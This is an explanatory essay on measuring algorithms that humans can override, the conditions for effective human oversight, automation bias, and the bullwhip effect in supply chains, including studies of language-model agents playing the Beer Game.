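Records of the recommendations people chose to follow can make an algorithm look better than it is, or make it look useless. Suppose a staffing program makes 100 recommendations. In 80 ordinary situations, following the recommendation saves ten minutes of labour, and in 20 unusual ones, following it wastes thirty. If managers always obeyed, the average saving would be (80 × 10 − 20 × 30) / 100 = 2 minutes. If they override all 20 bad recommendations, the remaining 80 will show an average saving of ten minutes, five times the program's true average. If they instead override 20 of the good ones, the remaining 80 will show no average saving.

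Even so, a firm can check some kinds of accuracy without making managers follow the program's instructions. If a program forecasts how many packages will reach a station in the next ten minutes, the firm can compare the forecast with the scans, regardless of how the manager staffed the station. The complaint about brief dips is largely about this kind of accuracy, so Amazon could check it against its existing records.

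Enforcing an algorithm's recommendations helps a firm measure what happens when people follow them. The firm can enforce them in some cases, chosen at random, and let people override them in the others. With enough cases, the two groups will be alike on average in every other respect, so a difference in results shows the effect of allowing overrides.

Firms can also learn a good deal without forcing workers to follow instructions. Alibaba randomised which of two algorithms gave the instructions and left packers free to ignore them. The test showed how the new algorithm performed with real packers, which is the performance Alibaba would get by adopting it. It could not show what would happen if everybody obeyed.

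### Blocking price changes at Zalando

Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, has tested partially enforcing its algorithm's discounts. The algorithm sets a discount for each product in each country every week, and category managers can override it with a bigger one. Their overrides covered about 7 per cent of prices but 15 per cent of revenue. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes two trials in which the company blocked these overrides for randomly chosen groups of products and allowed them for others.

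Managers had good and bad reasons for intervening. They knew their part of the fashion market and could spot a trend before it appeared in the data. But they always set the same discount in every country, and interviews confirmed that some distrusted the algorithm, partly because they could not see how it worked.

To limit the commercial risk, the first trial included only the half of overrides that the company's forecasts ranked lowest. The ranking compared the expected profit margin at the manager's price with that at the algorithm's price. The second trial included all overrides, whatever their predicted quality, and blocked every one in the treatment group.

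| | First trial | Second trial, products with an override |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides eligible for blocking | The half with the worst predictions | All |
| Countries and length | 12 countries, 15 days | 8 countries, 13 days |
| Effect of blocking on prices | Up 30% | Up 14% |
| Effect on revenue | Down 60% | Down 38% |
| Effect on profit | Up 237% | No significant change |

Zalando picked the overrides in the first trial because it expected them to do badly, so that trial does not show that the company should stop its managers from changing prices. The second trial does not support that conclusion either. When Huelden and colleagues divided its overrides by predicted quality, blocking the better half reduced profit. Blocking the worse half seemed to raise profit, but the effect was not statistically significant.

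The 237 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation. Half of the products in the first trial would have made a loss at the managers' prices and half a profit, so the percentage probably has a small base. Two weeks is also a short time in fashion, and a manager who discounts winter boots to clear them before spring may lose money in that fortnight but avoid a larger loss at the end of the season.

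These trials are still evidence against Amazon's argument. Zalando learned how good its managers' overrides were without imposing the algorithm's prices on the whole business, and it found a way to predict which overrides to block. Enforcing the algorithm's prices everywhere would have blocked the profitable overrides too. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) reports 23 further randomised tests of algorithmic pricing at Zalando, each lasting four to ten days.

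### Random enforcement in a warehouse

Moving workers between tasks is harder to randomise than changing prices. If a program moves a packer to unloading, the effects reach the packing line, the dock and the trailer, so comparing individual moves would give misleading results. A firm could randomise whole shifts instead. With 20 sites, two shifts a day and a 30-day trial, it would have 1,200 shifts to assign. The program's moves would be binding on half of them, and supervisors could cancel moves on the other half. Some effects would still carry over because one shift's backlog passes to the next, but assigning each site in blocks of several days would reduce this.

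Zalando's category managers did not know about the first trial, so it could not change what they proposed. But a supervisor would notice immediately that a move had become binding and might hide hours in response, so the firm would need to judge the trial by results that supervisors can't edit, such as scanned departure times. It would also have to let people stop a dangerous move on any shift. Shifts on which someone did so should stay in their original group for the analysis, because dropping them would remove the situations the program handles worst.

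Enforcing the software's instructions everywhere would leave most of these difficulties in place and provide no comparison group, so the difficulties don't favour it. Amazon's pilots could have provided such a group if the company had assigned enforcement at random. But if Amazon turns enforcement off wherever managers complain, it will tend to remain at the sites where it causes the least trouble, and the results there will make the software look better than it is.

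Comparing shifts where the program's moves are binding with shifts where they are optional would show whether overrides help. Showing whether the program itself helps would require a third group of shifts without it. If supervisors also recorded the moves they wanted to cancel on the binding shifts, the firm could find out which kinds of objection were usually right. If the firm made the moves binding on every shift without keeping such records, it would lose this information, as well as the kind of changes that van Donselaar and colleagues used to build a better ordering rule.

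## When human oversight makes a difference

To improve a program's results, a supervisor needs more than the right to override it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions. The supervisor must have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation to see what to do, be able to make a decision and follow through on it (which includes staying attentive), and want to reduce the risk. Competence makes these conditions easier to meet, so it isn't a separate one. Lack of time can undermine both knowledge and power.

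The shift supervisor in the missed-trailer example had the power to keep the fifth packer on the line, but not much else:

| What he needed | What he had at 18:15 |
|---|---|
| Power to intervene | The right to cancel the move within two minutes |
| Relevant information | Nothing from the program about the 19:30 departure |
| Time and attention | Two minutes, which he spent on a jammed conveyor |
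| Competence | Probably enough, if he had looked at the move |
| A reason to intervene | None, if the firm judged him only on how fast lorries were unloaded |

Some supervisors lack the power to influence the system they oversee. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work, which only seem to let a person influence the system.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how far it makes harm less likely or less severe. A supervisor could meet all four conditions and still fail this test by cancelling more good decisions than bad ones. The conditions help a firm design the job, but the firm has to look at results to find out whether the supervisor improves on the program.

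### Reviewing 1,200 recommendations an hour

Suppose a dispatch program makes 1,200 recommendations an hour and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one. Checking an hour's output would take about 6.7 hours, so the firm would need seven reviewers working without breaks. A single reviewer could properly check 180 recommendations an hour, or approve all 1,200 by spending three seconds on each.

Most firms would therefore show the reviewer only some of the recommendations. If 12 of the 1,200 are wrong and she checks 180 at random, she will see fewer than two mistakes on average. To do better, she needs a way to pick out the doubtful cases, and how much work this saves varies by system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one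 system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's. At the dispatch program's pace, those shares would occupy about 2.6 and 2.0 reviewers.

The program's own confidence can be a poor guide to which cases are doubtful. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, put questions on tasks ranging from general knowledge to spotting deception to more than 420 people and to GPT-5-mini, a small language model from OpenAI. The model was right 68.9 per cent of the time. Using its confidence to decide whether to take its answer or the people's raised this only to 69.3 per cent, because the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, so even always choosing correctly between them could not have added more than 8.9 points.

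### Measuring the human share

A person can approve every decision and still have almost no effect on the outcomes. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure the person's share of responsibility. They use "responsibility" to mean a causal contribution to the outcome, whether or not anyone deserves blame.

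The measure uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and an outcome that is nearly certain has almost none. For an outcome Z with possible values z,

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z).

If Y stands for everything the automation detects, calculates and selects, the human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z).

The numerator is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows Y. Douer and Meyer write it as H(Z/Y), where the slash means "given", not division. The share is 0 if the automation's outputs fully determine the outcome, and 1 if the outcome doesn't depend on them.

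For example, a program recommends holding half of all trailers and releasing the other half. A clerk makes the final decision and departs from 5 per cent of each kind of recommendation. Holds and releases remain equally common, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Once the recommendation is known, the only uncertainty left is whether the clerk will follow it:

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29.

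The clerk's share is therefore about 0.29. If she overrides 1 per cent of recommendations, it falls to about 0.08, even though she still makes the final decision on every trailer.

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system whose operator has the final say on which objects to attack. They assumed a rational operator who knows how good the automation is. The operator's share then falls as the automation gets better at telling targets from other objects. They measured this ability as the distance, in standard deviations, between the average readings for the two kinds of object. The operator's share is below 20 per cent when the automation's figure is more than twice the operator's, and close to zero when it is more than three times as high. The share rises again if the operator and the designers disagree strongly about which mistakes are worse, because the operator then has a reason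 to rely less on the automation.

In this application, a human in the loop, who must approve each action, and a human on the loop, who can stop it, have the same share in the decision. This result holds only because the model leaves out time and so treats the operator as always free to respond. When a supervisor is busy with a conveyor, the outcome depends on whether an action needs approval or goes ahead unless stopped.

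### An operator with no share at all

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to the control room of an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that one of 30 milk containers is empty, the operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. If the sensor is faulty, this ruins the remaining milk.

Each container produces 4.8 true alerts a day on average, while false alerts occur about once a month across the whole factory. An alert is therefore true 99.975 per cent of the time. The operators estimated that they could remember when they last filled a container well enough to tell whether it was empty about 90 per cent of the time. Flushing a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and inspecting an empty one costs 750 because it delays production.

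Suppose an alert arrives and the operator thinks there is still milk in the container. False alerts are so rare that the container is still 99.775 per cent likely to be empty. The expected cost of a needless inspection is therefore 0.99775 × 750, or about 748 shekels, while that of flushing by mistake is only 0.00225 × 5,040, or about 11. A rational operator should therefore obey every alert, even a suspicious one. The alert then determines the operator's action, X, so H(X | Y) and the operator's share are both zero. (The dairy paper expands the numerator as H(X,Y) − H(X), a misprint for the original model's H(X,Y) − H(Y).) Managers at the factory still tended to blame the operator for the ruined milk.

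The figure of zero depends on what the operator knows. With these costs, an inspection is worthwhile only if the operator's own judgement is correct about 99.8 per cent of the time. Nobody remembers 30 containers that well, but a screen could show when each was last filled. A full container lasts about four hours, so an alert half an hour after filling is almost certainly false. An operator with such a screen might save the factory one batch of milk a month.

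### High scores without benefit

That operator's share would still be close to zero, because true alerts far outnumber false ones. The measure shows how much a person changes the pattern of outcomes, which can differ greatly from how much the person improves them. In the following invented comparison, four clerks each handle 10,000 trailers. The program recommends hold and release equally often, and ten of its recommendations would send out a trailer with badly secured chemicals.

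| Clerk | Overrides | Human share | Dangerous releases prevented | Good decisions spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides 5 per cent at random | About 500 | 0.29 | 0.5 on average | About 500 |
| Tosses a coin for every trailer | About 5,000 | 1 | 5 on average | About 4,995 |
| Overrides only the ten dangerous releases | 10 | 0.01 | 10 | 0 |

The clerk who tosses a coin gets the highest possible score despite causing chaos, while the clerk who prevents every accident scores 0.01. A fifth clerk who always did the opposite of the recommendation would score zero, since anyone who knew the recommendation could predict the outcome.

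Douer and Meyer offer the measure as an estimate of how much a person contributes, and the rational operator in their application would not toss coins. For such an operator, a high share indicates useful independent information. A low share is a good reason to ask what the person is there to do. But a firm that wants to know whether oversight works has to compare the harm that occurs with and without the supervisor, including the full harm from rare disasters.

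### The ironies of automation

It is hard to stay ready for ten interventions in 10,000 decisions. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the human part of a job harder. Designers who regard operators as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators with the rest, which usually means watching the system and taking over when it fails. This causes several problems:

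- Skills fade without practice, but an operator usually has to take over when the process is behaving abnormally and needs more skill than usual.
- An operator in active control knows the current state of the process, and this knowledge takes time to build up. Some manual operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for it. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act with much less information.
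- Even a highly motivated person can't watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Requiring a written log doesn't solve this, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in.
- A firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions.

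Bainbridge's remedies include letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator. Automatic systems should also fail in obvious ways. If a person has to check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if others would be more efficient. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

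Bainbridge wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from aircraft, and not all of her argument applies to warehouses. The half-hour limit on attention applies to displays where little happens, whereas a reviewer with three seconds per recommendation has too much to look at. Loss of skill is a danger in both settings. A dispatcher who has approved the program's plans for two years may struggle to make one by hand when the program crashes.

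### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a program's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. Sterz and colleagues note that it is especially likely with reliable systems, because it is rational to attend to other work when a program rarely fails. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this can turn into what psychologists call "learned carelessness".

Always following a program does not prove bias. The dairy operator who obeys every alert is doing the best anyone could with the information available. Flushing the container would show bias if the operator had a screen showing that it was filled half an hour ago and had time to check.

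Xu and colleagues' experiment shows how hard it can be to help people catch a model's mistakes. For the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, they showed people the model's two likeliest answers, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, slightly above the model's own 37.7. But accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right and by only 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. People improved mainly by adopting correct suggestions, which is of little use to a firm that employs them to catch the model's errors. The participants were not specialists, though, and an experienced dispatcher might be harder to mislead about trailers.

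One possible remedy is to have people reach their own judgement before they see the program's. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to reduce the program's influence, although people like such systems less. Firms can encourage automation bias by accident. For example, a supervisor who has to write a report after every override may accept a doubtful recommendation to avoid the paperwork.

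### Are people and AI better together?

Until recently, the experimental evidence was discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. AI therefore usually improved people's performance, but the combination often did worse than the AI would have done alone.

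The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people did better, but adding people made the result 0.54 worse where the AI did better. In one set of experiments, people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy and the AI with 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

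These experiments predate the current generation of AI, so they are now partly of historical interest. They also gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice, people and AI together did 0.31 worse than the better of the two alone without this feedback, and 0.30 better with it. The second figure is uncertain, and no experiment directly compared feedback with no feedback, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap. Still, a dispatcher who never finds out whether it was worth holding a trailer may not learn when to trust the program.

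A 2026 experiment in stock control had a more encouraging result. Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, had 69 participants in a classroom play an ordering game based on real demand data. They had to balance lost sales against the cost of holding stock. A standard formula recommended each order, and in some versions a language model could revise it. The scores measure profit on a common scale:

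| Who decided on the order | Score |
|---|---|
| The formula | 0.376 |
| A person who saw the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| The language model, using the formula | 0.482 |
| The language model, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| A person who saw the language model's advice and reasoning | 0.534 |

People added most when they placed the final order themselves, especially when the language model failed to detect that an earlier order had been lost. Giving the model occasional guidance did not improve its results. The best result is an exception to the earlier pattern, because adding people helped even though the model did slightly better than people who had only the formula. One reason may be that players saw the demand in each period before ordering again, which gave them regular feedback. They also handled one product at a time, rather than checking 1,200 recommendations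 an hour.

When decisions have to be fast, people may add much less. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions. A support program blocked unsafe actions, leaving some participants with six choices and others with four, two or one. Only those with a single choice, and so nothing to decide, did better than the others, and they also felt less responsible when the drone crashed. Cutting the choices from six to two made no significant difference. In Douer and Meyer's model, someone who always accepts the one action on offer has a share of zero. Because the program was designed never to block the right action, the experiment can't show whether people would have caught its mistakes.

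Both experiments used simulations, and there is little evidence from real workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on overseeing AI either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely conceptual. In the more realistic warehouse and retail trials described in the previous section, the value of human changes also varied with what people knew about the products.

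### Overseeing the program instead of each decision

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people study how the system performs over a longer period and then change the program, the task or the organisation. The Responsibility Quantification model leaves out systemic oversight because it treats the program's abilities as fixed.

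Systemic oversight comes too late to stop an immediate mistake, so it can't replace an emergency stop, but it makes the time limit much easier to meet. Checking 1,200 recommendations as they appear takes nearly seven people, while one engineer can check them afterwards in 400 minutes, less than a day's work. An engineer who studied the labour-balancing program's past moves might notice that it often took packers off the line shortly before a trailer left, and could add departure times to its inputs, which would affect every later recommendation.

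## How sensible local orders produce unstable supply chains

In a chain of independent firms, each firm can order stock by a rule that makes sense given what it knows, yet the firms' orders can still swing far more than customers' purchases do. These swings are an emergent outcome, a pattern that components produce by interacting but that is no component's goal. Nobody decides on the swings, since no one has authority over all the firms. An engineer can correct a flaw in a labour-balancing program because one firm owns the program and the building it runs in, but these swings can occur without any faulty program to correct.

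Swings in orders grow as they pass from the customer up the supply chain, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect. Executives at Procter & Gamble coined the name, according to Chen, Drezner and colleagues in *The Bullwhip Effect*. Demand for the company's Pampers nappies was fairly constant, but retailers' orders to their wholesalers and distributors varied a good deal, and the orders reaching Procter & Gamble varied even more. Such swings are expensive because firms have to hold extra stock and can't tell whether to plan their labour and lorries around the average order or the largest one.

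### The Beer Game

Business schools have taught the effect since the 1960s with the Beer Game. Four players run a supply line made up of a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, with one player at each. Every week, each player decides only how many cases of beer to order from the next firm up or, at the factory, how many to produce. In a common version, each case in stock costs 50 cents a week and each case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players all try to keep the whole chain's costs low, but they can't talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. An order takes a week or two to reach the supplier, and the beer takes about two more weeks to arrive.

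Customers in the standard game buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week from then on. Nothing else changes, so each firm could settle into ordering eight a week, but players usually order far too much and then almost nothing.

Sterman (1989), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, used the game to find out why. He modelled each player as starting from an anchor, such as expected demand, and adjusting it to close the gap between the stock they had and the stock they wanted. This rule explained the players' orders well. He found that their main mistake was giving too little weight to beer they had ordered but not yet received.

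A simplified, invented case shows how much damage this does. A wholesaler sells exactly eight cases a week, has ten fewer in stock than it wants, and waits four weeks for every delivery. If it ignores goods on order, it sees the same shortage each week and orders the missing ten cases again:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock above or below target | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | +10 | +20 | +30 |
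| Order, ignoring goods on the way | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Order, counting goods on the way | 18 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Customers buy eight cases every week, but the distributor who receives the first set of orders sees demand more than double and then disappear. If the distributor makes the same mistake, it will pass even larger swings on to the factory.

Orders can become more variable up the chain even when players don't face an unexpected jump in demand. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory*, found this when they told everyone in advance how customer demand would vary and removed the usual operational causes of the bullwhip effect.

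### Swings without mistakes

If neglecting goods on order were the whole story, better training or better software would cure the bullwhip effect. But Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang argued in 1997 that it also arises when managers act rationally. They named four causes, illustrated here with invented figures:

| Cause | What a firm does | What its supplier sees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand-signal processing | Raises its forecast, and so its target stock, after a busy week | An order that rises by more than sales did |
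| Order batching | Sells 10 cases a day but orders 50 at a time to fill a lorry | 50 cases, then four days with no orders |
| Price fluctuations | Stocks up while a promotion lasts | A surge, then a lull |
| Rationing | Needs 100 cases, expects to get half of what it asks for, and orders 200 | Demand for 100 cases that nobody wants |

In their account of this work, Chen and colleagues list lead time, the delay between ordering and receiving goods, as a fifth cause. A longer lead time magnifies the effect of forecasting because each forecast has to cover more days.

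Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000), in *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, worked out how large the effect of forecasting and lead time must be. They made these assumptions:

- In every period the retailer orders enough to bring its stock up to a target. It counts goods on order, so it does not make the mistake Sterman found.
- The target covers forecast demand over L periods, plus any safety stock.
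- The forecast is the average of the last p periods' demand.
- Demand in each period is independent of demand in the others and has the same distribution.
- The retailer can return excess stock free of charge, so an order can be negative. This is unrealistic, but the researchers' simulations suggest that it makes little difference.

Simchi-Levi's *Analysis of Inventory Models with Limited Demand Information* defines L as the lead time plus one. If L = 2, goods ordered on Monday evening arrive on Wednesday morning.

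Let D be customer demand, q the retailer's order and y its target. The retailer replaces what it has just sold and adds any change in the target:

q(t) = D(t−1) + y(t) − y(t−1).

Without safety stock, the target is L times the average of the last p demands. Each period the newest demand enters that average and the oldest drops out, so the target changes by (L/p) × [D(t−1) − D(t−p−1)]. The order is therefore

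q(t) = (1 + L/p) D(t−1) − (L/p) D(t−p−1).

Because the two demands are independent, the variance of the order is the sum of the squared coefficients times the variance of demand:

Var(q) / Var(D) = (1 + L/p)² + (L/p)² = 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p².

Safety stock based on recent forecast errors can only add to this, so in general the formula is a lower bound. With L = 2 and p = 5, the ratio is 1 + 0.8 + 0.32 = 2.12, so orders vary more than twice as much as sales.

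Suppose a retailer orders enough each day to replace what it sold and to keep two days' worth of average sales in stock, using the average of the last five days. If customers buy ten extra cases one day, the average rises by two and the stock target by four, so the retailer orders 14 extra cases. Five days later, the busy day drops out of the average, and the retailer orders four fewer cases than usual. Each step is reasonable, but one busy day has caused both a surge and a dip in the supplier's orders.

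In a longer chain, each firm normally forecasts from the orders it receives, which already vary more than sales, so the ratios multiply. If all the firms see customer demand and forecast from that, the delays add up instead, and the formula applies with the total of all the L values in place of L. With L = 2 at every stage and p = 5, the ratios are:

| Orders placed by | Without shared demand data | With shared demand data |
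|---|---|---|
| First firm | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| Second firm | At least 4.49 | 3.88 |
| Third firm | At least 9.53 | 6.28 |

Sharing demand data helps more in longer chains, but it does not stop orders from varying more than sales. Even when every firm has the same data, forecast and ordering policy, the third firm's orders vary over six times as much as sales.

A firm can reduce the swings by using a longer average. Averaging over 20 periods instead of five lowers the first firm's ratio from 2.12 to 1.22, and a target that never changes lowers it to 1. But if customers start to buy eight cases a week instead of four, a retailer that never updates its target will order eight but still aim for a stock level suited to sales of four, so it will run out more often.

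More elaborate forecasting can make things worse for suppliers. Exponential smoothing, a common method, gives recent demand more weight. When it is set to forecast as accurately as a five-period average, Chen and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of order variance to demand variance of 2.87, compared with 2.12 for the average. If a retailer's software also estimates a trend, the retailer's orders will vary still more, even if demand has no trend, because the software keeps revising one more estimate.

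### Language models play the Beer Game

Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to agents built on language models. Each week, an agent received its own stock, backlog, latest incoming order and costs, then placed an order. In the best arrangement, the agents' average cost was 80 per cent lower than that of student teams at Georgia Tech.

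That comparison somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. Eleven student teams played the 20-week game used for it, after the researchers excluded a twelfth as an anomaly. The teams' costs ranged from 695.5 to 8,784.5, and a few very expensive games raised the average to 3,207, while the median was only 1,735. The best agents still averaged just 652, which is 62 per cent below the median team and 6 per cent below the best one. But GPT-5 mini without any special help averaged 2,142, which is below the student teams' average but above their median.

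The results depended heavily on the model. GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, incurred more than twice the students' average cost. The best results came from a small model in Alibaba's Qwen family, identified as Qwen-3 4B in the paper's text but as Qwen2.5 3B in one of its tables. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the costs are weak evidence of what newer ones could achieve.

The more worrying finding is how much the results varied when nothing else did. Long and colleagues ran a 25-week game 30 times for each model, with the same instructions and the same customer demand:

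| Agents | Average cost | Worst of 30 runs | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Qwen | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| Qwen with a budget limit | About 1,240 | About 1,570 | 12% |
| Qwen after further training | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

A firm that chose GPT-5 mini for its average cost could therefore pay more than twice that amount in a bad run.

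### Agent bullwhip

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can place different orders in the same situation. Long and colleagues found that, in a given week, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, the wholesaler's differed more, and the distributor's and factory's differed most. The differences grew from week to week, because an unusual order changes a firm's stock and so affects its later orders.

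"Agent bullwhip" compares how much two firms' orders for the same week vary between repeated games, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect compares how much their orders vary over time within one game. Agent bullwhip is present when the supplier's variance between games is larger than the customer's, or when a single firm's variance between games grows over time.

The total variance of a firm's order q can be split into two parts:

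Var(q) = Var(E[q | D]) + E[Var(q | D)].

The first term is the variation that comes from customer demand D, after averaging out the agents' inconsistency. The second is the variation that remains when demand is fixed, which comes from the agents alone. To isolate the second term, the researchers held customer demand at four cases every week. Orders still varied between runs, especially at the factory.

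A simplified model explains why small inconsistencies matter. Suppose each agent's target stock fluctuates at random with variance σ². A target that is one case too high makes this week's order one case too large and next week's one case too small, which gives the retailer's orders a variance of 2σ². Each firm further up amplifies the variation it receives by a factor of at least Γ and adds 2σ² of its own, so the variance at the k-th firm is at least

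2σ² (1 + Γ + Γ² + … + Γᵏ⁻¹).

The exponential smoothing formula gives Γ = 2.87 with the settings used earlier. The minimum variance is 2σ² at the retailer, 7.7σ² at the wholesaler, 24σ² at the distributor and 71σ² at the factory. If each agent's target is typically off by one case, the factory's orders will typically be off by more than eight, even though customers buy the same amount every week. Like Chen and colleagues' model, this one allows negative orders, so the exact figures matter less than how quickly the variance grows.

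### What steadied the agents

Long and colleagues tried four ways of reducing costs or making them more predictable.

The simplest safeguard was a budget limit, which stopped an agent that had run out of beer from placing a huge order. In the 20-week game it cut costs by 25 per cent for GPT-5 mini and 41 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. In the longer game it halved the variation between Qwen's runs, but the researchers set that limit at twice total customer demand, a figure no real firm knows in advance. They acknowledge that a loose limit gives little protection and that a tight one can stop a firm from responding to a real increase in demand.

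Sharing the current week's customer demand with all four agents cut costs by 18 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 25 per cent for Llama and 7 per cent for Qwen. Adding five weeks of past demand and an analysis of its volatility helped GPT-4o mini a great deal, but the more advanced models did worse with the additional information than with current demand alone.

Asking the model for each order 10 or 100 times and using the most common answer did not make the chain more reliable. Long and colleagues conclude that the model lacked a stable ordering policy. It overreacted to backlogs and neglected goods already on order, as people do, and repeating the question often produced the same poor reasoning. Voting can remove some of the randomness in each order, but the remaining randomness still grows as orders pass up the chain to the factory.

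Further training worked best. The Qwen agents played many simulated games with random demand, and the training reinforced choices that led to lower costs than in comparable games. A single model learned from all four positions, and each firm then used its own copy, which received only that firm's information. Average cost fell by 40 per cent, and the trained agents' worst run cost less than the untrained agents' average.

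When they instead trained a separate model for each firm, using only that firm's experience and costs, the chain did worse than with no training at all. The experiment doesn't establish that agents have to be rewarded for cutting the whole chain's costs, because the most successful version of the shared training also scored each order on the ordering agent's own later costs. The important difference seems to be that one model learned to order from every position in the chain. Independent firms could copy this only by pooling data or sharing a model, and competitors may be reluctant to do either.

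### Conflicting results on shared stock data

Two other simulation studies used language models mainly to imitate human players. In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026) combined weaker and stronger models from DeepSeek and OpenAI. They found a bullwhip effect in every kind of team, even though the agents knew the range of customer demand. Like Sterman's players, the agents gave too little weight to goods on order. A conventional formula that subtracted those goods produced no statistically significant bullwhip effect in the same simulation.

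Replacing a weak wholesaler, distributor or factory agent with a stronger one reduced that agent's own costs but raised the total for the chain. A stronger retailer helped the chain a little, perhaps because only the retailer saw real demand rather than another agent's distorted orders. Jiang and colleagues describe this behaviour as self-interested, but the agents were doing what the game rewarded, which was minimising their own costs. A logistics firm that judges new ordering software only by the costs of the site that installs it could therefore miss higher costs elsewhere in the chain.

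Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, asked whether 11 language models could reproduce the results of nine published experiments with people. One was Croson and Donohue's finding that orders vary less when players can see one another's stock. The three simulation studies disagree about this:

| | Long and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
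|---|---|---|---|
| Customer demand | Four cases a week, then eight | Random, from zero to eight | Random, from zero to eight |
| Length of game | 20 or 25 weeks | 20 weeks | 48 weeks |
| Effect of sharing stock data | Little benefit, and often larger swings | Smaller swings in every kind of team | Clearly smaller swings for 2 of 11 models |

An appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper also reports a significant reduction for a third model. Differences in the models may explain part of the disagreement, since Jiang and colleagues included models designed to reason at length before answering, while Zhang and colleagues left them out. The pattern of demand may also matter, because stock figures are harder to interpret when demand has just doubled without warning. None of the studies varied these factors one at a time.

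Experiments with people have also given mixed results. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2023 replication of Croson and Donohue's experiment at two universities, in which sharing stock data significantly reduced the variation in orders at only one. The case for sharing customer demand data is stronger, because both Chen and colleagues' mathematics and Long and colleagues' experiments support it.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the models' choices were spread differently from people's. For one of the strongest models, this difference accounted for more than 70 per cent of the mismatch with people in the Beer Game. Simulated players are therefore a poor substitute for people in studies of the bullwhip effect, which depend on measuring the spread of orders.

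### Do real industries amplify demand?

The bullwhip effect seems to be less general in US industries than the game suggests. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compares the variance of the goods flowing into each industry with the variance of its sales. It finds the effect in wholesaling, but generally not in retailing or in most manufacturing industries.

One reason is that firms often have good grounds for smoothing demand. A toy maker knows that Christmas is coming, so it can build up stock from the summer instead of hiring a huge workforce for December. Its production then varies less than its sales. This smoothing had a large effect on the results. Of the 75 industries that Cachon and colleagues studied, 39 amplified demand in the raw figures, but 61 did so once the researchers removed seasonal patterns.

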